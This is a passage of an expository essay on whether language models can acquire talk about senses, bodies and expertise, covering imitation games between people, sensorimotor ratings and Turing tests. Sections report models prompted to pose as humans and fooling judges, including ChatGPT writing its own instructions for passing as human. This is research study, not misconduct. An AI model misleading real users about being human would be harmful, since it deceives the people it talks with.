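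The pitch game helps to rule out another explanation, that people find it easier to feign an ability they lack than to hide one they have. In this game, the pretenders who passed had perfect pitch and hid it, while those who were caught lacked it and claimed to have it. In all three games, the successful pretenders belonged to a minority that lives among the majority and hears its talk. But people with perfect pitch can hear everything that other people hear, so only the success of the colour-blind and blind pretenders is evidence that people can learn to talk about a sense they lack.

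The comparison is still imperfect because the judges differ as well as the pretenders. A blind judge probably knows from experience what sighted people get wrong about canes and kerbs, while a sighted judge has rarely had to think about what seeing involves and may not know what to ask. Some of the blind pretenders' success may be due to poor questions. Arsal and colleagues also point out that some participants played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

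### Describing how to cross a street

Arsal and colleagues changed the game so that every respondent faced the same task. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud while imagining crossing a road at traffic lights. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and one from the age of three, though most had some slight remaining vision. The sighted participants had said they did not often mix with blind people. Each person gave one genuine account and one while pretending to belong to the other group, for 32 accounts in all.

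In a genuine account of crossing a road, one blind person explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane protect a walker from cars turning left, and that the straight part of the kerb helps the walker and guide dog line up for the crossing. A sighted person pretending to be blind mentioned traffic noise, beeping signals and a cane, but not how to line up. A blind person pretending to be sighted described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver turning right.

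The researchers then recruited 221 judges: 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who seldom mixed with blind people, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get about. The judges took the accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The researchers measured how well they did this with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which in its simplest form is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

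H is the share of genuine accounts that judges call genuine, and F is the share of pretended accounts that they call genuine. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who cannot tell the two kinds of account apart has a d′ of 0. For a judge who favours neither answer, a d′ of 0.94 corresponds to about 68 per cent correct, and 0.24 to about 55 per cent.

| Judges | d′ when sighted people pretended to be blind | d′ when blind people pretended to be sighted |
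|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Only the 0.24 figure did not differ significantly from chance. Blind judges were again good at catching sighted pretenders. But the sighted judges also caught blind pretenders more often than chance, which conflicts with the earlier result. The blind judges found the same pretenders convincing, perhaps because they too knew about sighted walking only from what others had told them.

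The specialists, who had taught for 13 years on average, were not significantly better than other sighted judges at recognising sighted pretenders. This is some evidence against the idea that contact with a group teaches people to recognise how its members talk, although nobody measured how much of the specialists' contact was conversation. Length may also have helped all the judges, because genuine blind accounts averaged 338 words and sighted imitations averaged 184. It gave judges no such clue about the blind pretenders, whose accounts were about as long as genuine sighted ones.

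Arsal and colleagues conclude that the blind pretenders lacked the interactional expertise to pass as sighted. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, they suggest that someone who has never seen may be unable to say what seeing is like. Eight pretenders and one street are limited evidence for such broad conclusions. The blind participants also always gave their genuine account first, while the sighted ones always pretended first. However, the judges could not ask follow-up questions, which should have made pretenders harder to catch.

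Another explanation, compatible with Collins's theory, is that sighted people talk constantly about televised tennis but hardly ever about where they look when they cross a road, so blind people have had little chance to learn how to talk about crossing a road. Researchers could test this by giving the same pretenders some visual topics that sighted people often discuss and others that they rarely mention. If blind people passed only on the often-discussed topics, the obstacle would be that sighted people say too little about the others. A language model that learned only from text would face the same obstacle.

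### Madeleine and the need for a body

Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could do almost nothing for herself, but Sacks reported that she was completely fluent. Lenat attributed this to her long conversations with the people who looked after her. He argued that if she could learn a language without using a normal human body, a computer could too.

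Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a sense of front and back, and that she could feel movement and the pull of gravity. Sacks's account supports them. In it, her hands had normal feeling, and at about sixty she learned to use them and began to model heads in clay. Madeleine is thus an example of someone who spoke fluently with very little practical experience, but her case cannot show what a speaker with no body could learn. The only evidence for her fluency is Sacks's description, which Collins and Evans call unreliable for their purposes because he was writing with a different aim.

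Collins sided with Lenat about language. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepted that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, as in the example of the talking lion. He called this the social embodiment thesis. He rejected the individual embodiment thesis, that each speaker needs such a body to learn the language.

In 2020 he conceded that his support for Lenat had been too hasty. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes with much the same company as a baby but never learn to talk, and attempts to teach chimpanzees have had very limited success. Immersion in a language is therefore not enough without the right sort of brain, and human brains evolved together with human bodies. Madeleine had inherited such a brain, although her own body could do very little, so her fluency does not show that computers, which have not inherited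 one, could learn as she did.

Collins now separated three meanings of "body". The individual body is one person's own, with its particular abilities. The species body is the body typical of a species, which influences both the language its members develop and the brains they inherit. The generalised body is any body with basic senses such as orientation and movement. Madeleine's individual body was very unusual, but she belonged to the human species and had a generalised body. A computer without sensors or limbs doesn't belong to such a species or have a generalised body.

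Dreyfus and Selinger's reply is about the generalised body. Collins objected that dogs and lions have one too, so it cannot explain why people talk and those animals do not. He argued that it could matter only for computers, and that nobody had worked out how many senses a creature could lose before its body no longer counted as generalised. He left open whether engineers could build a suitable artificial brain, and whether that brain would need a body.

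Language models have since weakened the argument from dogs. They converse fluently without an inherited brain or an upbringing, so fluency does not require a brain that evolved in a human body. But they learn from far more words than Madeleine can have heard, and may have become fluent in a very different way. Their fluency alone does not show whether they understand words for sights and movements as she did, or as a sighted person does.

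### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system could not learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

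The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can send congratulations, because B responded to earlier inventions that way. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot work out a useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

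They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Their underlying argument is that a learner cannot discover this relation from text alone, because text contains the expressions but not the things they are used to talk about.

The story also includes a prediction that an unfamiliar practical request would expose the octopus. This prediction has not held up well for language models. A current model can suggest how to fend off a bear with sticks, partly because its training text covers bears, sticks and weapons, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But this does not refute the definition, because a defender can say that the model is passing on what other people worked out from their dealings with the world.

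*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models exploit connections between words and the world that human writers have already made, without having such connections themselves. It says they succeed where their training text contains enough accurate and consistent examples. *Language writ large* likewise holds that models have no sensorimotor grounding, which is the link through the senses and movement between a word and the thing it refers to. It suggests that their success may come from regularities that appear in human language at a very large scale.

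*Symbols and grounding in large language models* leaves the definition open, because informed people still disagree about how much human meaning depends on grounding. It proposes asking whether models make mistakes about the concepts for which grounding should matter. This question is more useful for finding out what a model can learn from text, because experiments can help answer it.

### What word statistics preserve

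Text might contain a good deal of information about the senses, because people's choice of words depends partly on what they perceive. Suppose someone counts how often four colour words occur near three other words in a small collection of text. These numbers are invented:

| | near "flame" | near "lemon" | near "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| orange | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| yellow | 3 | 6 | 0 |
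| blue | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, that describes the company a word keeps. A common measure of how similar two vectors are, the cosine, multiplies them entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the vectors' lengths. For red and orange this gives

(8×6 + 0×3 + 1×0) / (√65 × √45) ≈ 0.89

The same calculation gives 0.80 for orange and yellow, but only 0.44 for red and yellow. Blue scores 0.25 with red and less with the other two. So a program that has never received an image can place orange between red and yellow, and blue far from all three.

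The counts do not determine what any of the colours looks like. They would be identical if the four words named musical notes and appeared in the same contexts. But the relations between the words become useful once something links a few of them to the world. If someone gave the program a red sample and a yellow one, it could use those relations to narrow the search for orange.

Language models build much longer vectors from much more text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that models recover parts of the structure of perceived colour from text alone. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) adds that models can reproduce the associations people make between colours and adjectives. Similarly, the colour-blind pretenders had learned from conversation how the colours are related, including colours they could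 not tell apart.

### Rating words for the senses and the body

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they experience various concepts through each of the senses and through actions of different parts of the body. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and compare the answers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 words. They covered 18 features in three groups:

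- seven features that do not directly concern a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is
- six senses, including the sense of one's internal state
- actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand or the foot

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text only, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. Because people disagree about such ratings, the researchers used the agreement between one person and another as their standard. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other.

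| Features | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory features | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Six senses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Five kinds of movement | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The models trained only on text matched people on some of the non-sensory features but on none of the senses or movements. A model could fall short of this standard and still agree with people to some extent. The researchers also compared whole patterns of similarity, such as whether pasta is closer to noodles than to roses. In this comparison, the OpenAI models did worst on movement, while the two Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses. Whether a word was concrete or abstract did not account for the overall pattern.

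Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom put movements into words, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. A model's ratings cannot distinguish between the two, just as the street-crossing accounts could not show whether blind pretenders were limited by their lack of sight or by having heard too little about how sighted people use it. Under either explanation, we would expect a model to learn less from text about movement than about emotion.

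Training on images seems to help. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was larger for features that people associate with sight, and the strength of this association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in that advantage, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. GPT-4 also matched people well on touch and hand movements, perhaps because people can often handle the things they see. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and their makers had disclosed little about how they trained them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from training on images.

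Gemini's zeros in the table suggest that images are not enough, and so does a later result for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that the model's ratings for sight barely correlated with people's (−0.08).

Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of other words. They scored how closely the model's pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Ratings for taste improved least, from a correlation of 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because most words have little to do with taste, which left the model little to learn from. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the score for English words, to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model improved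 on movement too.

This extra training gave the model more reports by people who had smelled and kicked things, but no experience of doing so itself. The improvement on new words and in another language suggests that the model already held relevant information and had been using it badly. However, a version that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers instead of ratings hardly improved at rating words. The training may therefore have taught the model a particular kind of task more than it deepened a general understanding of the senses.

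A model's ratings may also agree closely with human ratings because the published human ratings were in its training data. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. Researchers fit an equation that predicts human ratings from older, simpler word vectors, then test it on words left out of the fitting. These vectors record only how people use words, so successful predictions would show that language use contains the information needed to predict the ratings.

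*Words that make SENSE* (2026) applies a similar method to invented words, whose ratings no model could have memorised. It compares the predictions with how often people chose each invented word for a given sense or part of the body. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste, but only 0.18 for smell and 0.16 for touch. It was 0.57 for torso movements and −0.14 for mouth movements. Invented words have no history of use, so the clues must come from their sound and spelling, and the results may not hold for ordinary words. Still, they are evidence against a simple rule that text carries information about sight and hearing but none about the body.

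The models in Xu and colleagues' study are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* covers 21 more recent ones, including leading commercial models, and concerns abstract concepts, which people also connect with feelings, bodily states and social situations. In two experiments borrowed from cognitive science, the models had to give the properties of a concept, and their answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. The researchers also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found internal features related to the senses, bodily states and social life. The models evidently contain some of the relevant information, but when they produce properties of their own, they do not use it as people do.

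Newer models have thus not closed the gap, at least for abstract concepts. Listing a concept's properties is also a different task from rating a feature the examiner has named. Similarly, for a blind person pretending to be sighted, answering a question about Hawk-Eye is different from describing unprompted how a sighted person crosses a road. Listing and rating are still both verbal tests. A model that correctly rates "kick" as an action of the leg has learned something true about kicking, but it would need other abilities to control a robot's leg.

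## Language models in imitation games against people and specialists

A psychologist who asks a model to rate the word "kick" chooses the questions in advance. In an imitation game, the judge makes up questions as the game goes on and can follow up on weak answers, so how hard it is to pretend depends greatly on what the judge knows.

Suppose the judge is a baker and asks why a loaf spread out flat in the oven. A pretender who has read about bread reasonably answers that the dough probably rose for too long. The baker then mentions that the dough sprang straight back when he pressed it. Dough that has risen too long does not do that, so another baker would drop the first explanation and ask about the flour or the shaping. A judge who had never baked would not have thought to mention that detail and could not have assessed the reply.

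The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "friendly conversation" with a machine from "aggressive probing" of it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, matches the first to ordinary users, who tend to take a model's answers as they would a person's, and the second to experts in AI, who know where to look for gaps. Either an AI expert or a baker may expose the machine, but only the baker, who knows how bread goes wrong, can ask questions that reveal much about its grasp of baking.

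### Passing as an ordinary person

The Turing test is the version of the game with a machine, and most of its judges have been laypeople. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported some of the most careful tests of this kind, having released their first results in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The 284 participants, who took turns as judge and witness, were psychology students at the University of California San Diego and paid online workers. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

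Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that the judges could detect a poor imitation of a human. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human.

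| Machine and instructions | Students | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guesses will choose the machine as the human half the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt much more often than that, so they responded to a difference between it and the real people but misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each witness with his own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit his idea of a person better than a person does. The students shared slang and knew the same lunch spots, but most of them picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

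Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute games and 205 online workers. GPT-5 with the persona prompt won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. In earlier three-party tests of older models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

The judges' questions limit what can be concluded from these results. Of the five-minute games, 61 per cent included small talk and half included questions about opinions, feelings or experiences, but only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. A machine could therefore do well by hiding the kind of knowledge that a pretender has to show to specialists.

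The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 per cent to 73 per cent without changing what the model had learned. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write working computer programs and ELIZA could do little more than turn a user's phrases back into questions. A win rate with lay judges, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to what a system knows.

Bergen thought the models in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* were able to seem human but less able to figure out what seeming human would take. A test in Finland soon gave reason to doubt that this limit would last.

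### Judges with inside knowledge

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finns to be hard to fool. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier games between people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found majority Finns difficult to imitate.

In May 2026, 36 participants each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own instructions for playing a human. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were unsure, which gives an identification ratio of 0.03. The model could evidently work out how to seem human, at least when asked to.

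The judges' reasons explain part of the model's success. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in a total of 23 exchanges. They were right in two and wrong in 15. One judge asked what advice each respondent would give their ten-year-old self. The human suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, but the judge decided the model was the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

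In imitation games between people, language had been the most accurate clue, because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. The Finnish judges also relied on this clue when the pretender was a language model, which had learned Finnish differently from a human outsider. They did better when they probed for known habits of language models (a ratio of 0.29), but they did this in only 24 exchanges. A judge can catch a machine this way without finding any fault in its knowledge of Finland.

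Rock climbers are closer to the practitioners this question is about. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study in which climbers could ask ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber anything they thought would tell the two apart. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on bodily experience. It could use the slang and give the facts, but could not speak convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

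In Jones and Bergen's study, by contrast, questions about human experiences were among the least useful to the judges. They point out that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Climbers have presumably written less about what fear does to their grip, and they are better at noticing when a description of it is wrong. The pilot also used an older model, so a current one might do better with the same judges. The pilot is still the most relevant of these tests, because its judges knew from practice what they were asking about.

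A person's friends are, in a sense, specialists on that person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of the researcher's messages. When friends and colleagues chatted with both the researcher and the system, they identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the system and a friend both imitated the researcher, and the judges chose the system seven times. *Who are you?* also describes an experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods of imitating someone did far better against strangers than against the person's acquaintances. This is direct evidence that a judge's knowledge makes the game harder for the imitator.

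### Picking out the real Dennett

An older experiment compared specialists with other judges. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without selecting the best. Judges saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

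The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51 per cent of the time, while the researchers had expected 80 per cent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48 per cent. Ordinary participants, who were asked to pick the answer written by a human philosopher, scored close to chance.

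Finding one answer among five is harder than choosing between two. Under the statistical model behind d′, the measure used in the street-crossing study, choosing correctly among five answers 51 per cent of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, or to choosing correctly between two about 77 per cent of the time. The experts could tell Dennett's answers from the language model's fairly well, though far from perfectly. A background in philosophy seems to have helped them more than their knowledge of Dennett.

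Nobody could ask the model a follow-up question, which protected it from the kind of probing the baker did. The researchers checked its answers for text copied from Dennett and found that copying did not explain its success. GPT-3 is many generations old, so its score does not show how well a current model would do. But the experiment showed early on that people who know a writer's work well can mistake a model's prose for the writer's.

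### How many judges are enough

Researchers often report that judges "could not tell them apart" when the judges' score did not differ significantly from chance. With few judges, the score may not differ significantly from chance even if the judges can tell the difference quite well.

Suppose judges can really identify the human 70 per cent of the time. A researcher tests ten of them and, following the usual convention, reports a difference only if guessing would give so lopsided a score less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten guessers will split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11 per cent of the time, so eight correct verdicts are not enough, and the researcher needs nine. The probability of getting at least nine from these judges is

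10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

The researcher would miss the difference in 85 of 100 such tests. More judges help, but slowly:

| Judges, each giving one verdict | Correct verdicts needed | Probability of getting them if judges are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 36 | 25 | 61% |
| 100 | 61 | 98% |

In the friends' game, 13 of the 20 verdicts were correct. Wellyanto and colleagues calculate that guessing would produce a result at least this uneven 26 per cent of the time, and they treat it as only suggestive. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the result is compatible with friends being right anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent of the time, so it does not establish whether the system fooled them.

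By the same standard, the Finnish identification ratio of 0.03 has a range of about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of this range, the judges would be about as successful as colour-blind judges were at catching colour-sighted pretenders. The Finnish judges also gave 178 verdicts on single exchanges, which narrow the range to between −0.21 and 0.15. This is better evidence that the judges had little success, though they could still have had a modest ability to spot the model.

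Jones and Bergen's results are more reliable. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games, far more than guessing could explain. Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 independent verdicts. The Dennett experts gave about 250 verdicts, but on only ten sets of answers, so a few unusually good or bad answers could have changed the score.

### Why a pass might be evidence of understanding

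Even a large, well-run test leaves open what a pass means. Turing's argument starts from the fact that we can't observe another person's understanding directly, so we infer it from what the person says and does. According to Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, the reasoning is that if a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, we should be prepared to draw the same conclusion about the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists nine objections that Turing discussed, including the argument that a machine might say all the right things without being conscious. Turing replied that someone who held this view consistently would have to doubt that anyone else could think.

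Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". A student may have memorised the answer to one question, but can hardly have memorised the answers to every question that might follow. A reader's comment on the forum post *The flawed Turing test* points out that Turing's test has no set curriculum, so nobody can teach to it. It also has no fixed pass mark, since the machine only has to do as well as the person it is compared with.

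Robert French argued in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that such an examiner had even more power than Turing realised, and could use typed questions alone to expose any machine that was not a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human being. For instance, the examiner could ask how well an invented word would suit a breakfast cereal, and a person's answer would draw on associations formed over a lifetime. Language models have since passed fifteen-minute tests without being copies of people in any of these respects. But the judges in those tests mostly made small talk, so French could still be right about a longer test by a more cunning examiner.

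The comparison with other people is the best argument for the criterion, but that comparison depends on more than behaviour. A teacher trusts an oral exam partly because she knows how students learn and how little they can memorise. If she discovered that a student was getting answers through an earpiece, she would stop trusting the exam even if every answer had been right. Similarly, we need to know what could produce a machine's answers before we can judge how much they prove.

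### The man in the room

John Searle argued in 1980 that even a perfect performance would not show understanding. In his story, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows an English rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. His replies read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer does only what the man does.

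The best-known response to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics reply that the man would then have two sets of abilities, and that what he can report in English does not settle whether the other set amounts to understanding Chinese. This reply shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow from the man's ignorance alone, but it does not show that the system understands anything.

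Other critics suggested putting the program into a robot, so that cameras and limbs would connect its words with things. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) weakens this kind of answer by pointing out that a human brain, at the lowest level, just fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that meaning somehow results. A description of a system's smallest steps therefore cannot by itself show that the system understands nothing.

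Giving the room a robot body matters for a practice such as cooking, whichever side is right about understanding. If someone asks for a dumpling recipe in Chinese, the man in the room can pass out an excellent one that he could not cook from himself. With cameras, arms and a suitable program, the room might be able to make dumplings, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it understood the word "dumpling". No imitation game can settle that disagreement, because Searle grants from the start that the replies are perfect.

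### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's 1981 objection is about how a machine produces its replies. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and gives its next line. It could pass a test of that length, but all the intelligence in its answers would come from the programmers.

By a rough calculation, the table would need far more entries than a model's training text could supply. The conversations in Jones and Bergen's longer games had a median of 22 messages, about half of them from the judge. If a judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 11 turns, there would be 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, possible sequences of questions. A model's training text contains trillions of words, or something over 10¹². Even if every word were a complete entry, the table would cover about one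 sequence in 10²¹.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses this kind of growth to defend the test. For a long enough conversation, the table would not fit in the universe, so a machine that can pass must be doing something other than looking up answers. Block could accept this, because he needed only an imaginary machine to show that intelligence does not consist in giving sensible replies. His argument refutes a definition of intelligence, but a long conversation with an unpredictable judge is still good evidence that a machine is not using a simple table.

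Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally the kind of machine Block describes. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more plausible worry is that they succeed by combining familiar examples and fail when a case is too unlike those examples. Block's objection does not settle whether this is true, and a friendly conversation will rarely include a case that tests it.

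### A pretender that has read the judges' work

Turing's examiner could surprise a student because no student has read everything. A language model has learned from a large share of what specialists have published, probably including papers and forum posts by some of its judges. Even if the judges can ask anything, the first questions they think of are likely to have been answered in print already.

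This also makes talking well weaker evidence of judging well. In the years it took Collins to learn to talk as physicists did, he also learned much about how they judged problems. It is hard for people to become fluent in specialist talk any other way, so their fluency is a reasonable sign that they have learned the judgement too. A model may learn the talk without learning the judgement to the same degree.

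Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues of "digital twins", models given a person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. Across 164 measures, the twins' responses correlated with those of the people they copied at only 0.20, and the twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual. This is some evidence that a twin could match a population without matching the person it copies, and a brief conversation might not reveal the difference.

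It also matters whether someone prepared the machine for the test. *The flawed Turing test* contrasts a system designed to pass with one that was built to deal with rats and unexpectedly passes. The second result would be much more impressive, because there would be less reason to suspect tricks that work only in the test. Current chatbots fall somewhere between these cases, since developers train them for general conversation and a persona prompt then adapts them to the game.

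Judges can restore some of the surprise by inventing a case on the morning of the test, or by changing a detail halfway through, as the baker did. If a model revised its diagnosis correctly in many such cases, bakers would have good evidence that it judges bread problems as they do, regardless of what it had read. None of the tests of language models described here was that demanding.

Even that test would not measure performance, and Turing intended this. He liked the typed format because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. The judge in such a game has already done part of the baker's work by noticing that something is wrong with the dough and describing it. A baker at the bench has to notice the problem himself, in time to act on it, and then sell the loaf.

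## A fringe physics paper, altered puzzles and new mathematics

Harry Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. It made the radical argument that their interferometers, which send laser light through tubes under vacuum, could not detect the waves. One recipient remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But the physicists recognised the paper as fringe science and did not study it further.

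Collins and Thorne use this episode to argue that language models cannot acquire some scientific judgement, because scientists learn it in conversation and write little of it down. The paper's author could talk like a physicist, but the physicists still had to judge whether his paper was worth their time.

### How physicists decide what to ignore

Collins combined the physicists' answers with his own knowledge of the field and arrived at eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, had never come across an article like this by him, and thought he had achieved little in science. The same few names kept turning up among the journal's authors and in its citations. Something about the style also counted against the paper, and it read like a typical attack on relativity, a kind of paper physicists had long stopped taking seriously. Collins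 himself added that the physicists' training had taught them which assumptions to share, such as that the tubes should be empty, and which journals not to read.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements in small, closed groups, mostly by talking, and that nobody invites language models into those groups. They grant that a model might reach the same verdict from written sources, since mainstream physicists write so little about detectors with air in them. But a rule that rejected whatever was rare in print would also reject every radical new idea, which physicists do not do. One respondent mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Physicists also gave a hearing to Joe Weber, a respected pioneer of the field, when he claimed that bar detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had thought.

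Some of the eight reasons are easy to check from written sources. A model with a search tool can look up an author's publications and see who cites whom. Collins and Thorne reply that no one could say how much self-citation is too much, and joke that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail the test. But the physicists had no exact threshold either, and a model does not need one. It is harder to find a written substitute for "Never heard of him." That remark means something from a physicist who has attended the conferences for twenty years, because she would have heard of anyone important. A model's training text may include both cranks and laureates, so the model would need another sign of who matters.

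The case of the fringe paper is good evidence of how physicists decide what to ignore, but it does not show what a model would have decided, because Collins and Thorne do not report asking a model to assess the paper.

They also consider whether models could learn from speech, and think the technology is nearly ready. One difficulty is that scientists control who takes part in their conversations, while a model that absorbed everybody's talk would have no such filter. Another is that even a model placed among the gravitational-wave physicists would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. Collins lacks one too, and thinks it is what his own judgement is still missing after 45 years among those physicists.

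### Glass doors and dirty goats

Models keep getting better at questions they used to fail. Collins and Thorne argue that this is consistent with models learning only what people have written, because people keep writing more down. A model's answers become more reliable as specialists come to agree and their writing reflects it, or when developers correct the answers by hand.

Their main illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host shows a contestant three closed boxes, one with a car inside and two with goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because this doubles the chance of winning the car.

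In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of this puzzle that differed only in having glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. About a year later it gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne presume that the model had learned the answer from online discussion of Fraser's version, or that its developers had added it.

Collins then tried another version, with solid doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so remains a puzzle, but the result is more awkward for them than they suggest. Probably no one had published this version, so the model must have used something more general than a stored answer about glass.

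### A goat after the apocalypse

To test how models handle a truly new question, Collins and Thorne wrote another variation. A few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to box B. In late April 2025 the researchers asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch, and all 20 recommended it. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse only as a detail that made no difference.

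They also asked people, and kept ten of the 14 replies. All ten considered that a goat, which gives milk and meat, might now be worth more than a car. Six advised staying with box A, three said the answer depended on which prize the contestant wanted, and one chose box C, where the goat was visible.

The calculation is the same for both prizes. At the start, the car is equally likely to be in any of the boxes. If it is in A, the host can open either B or C, and opens C half the time. If it is in B, he has to open C. So

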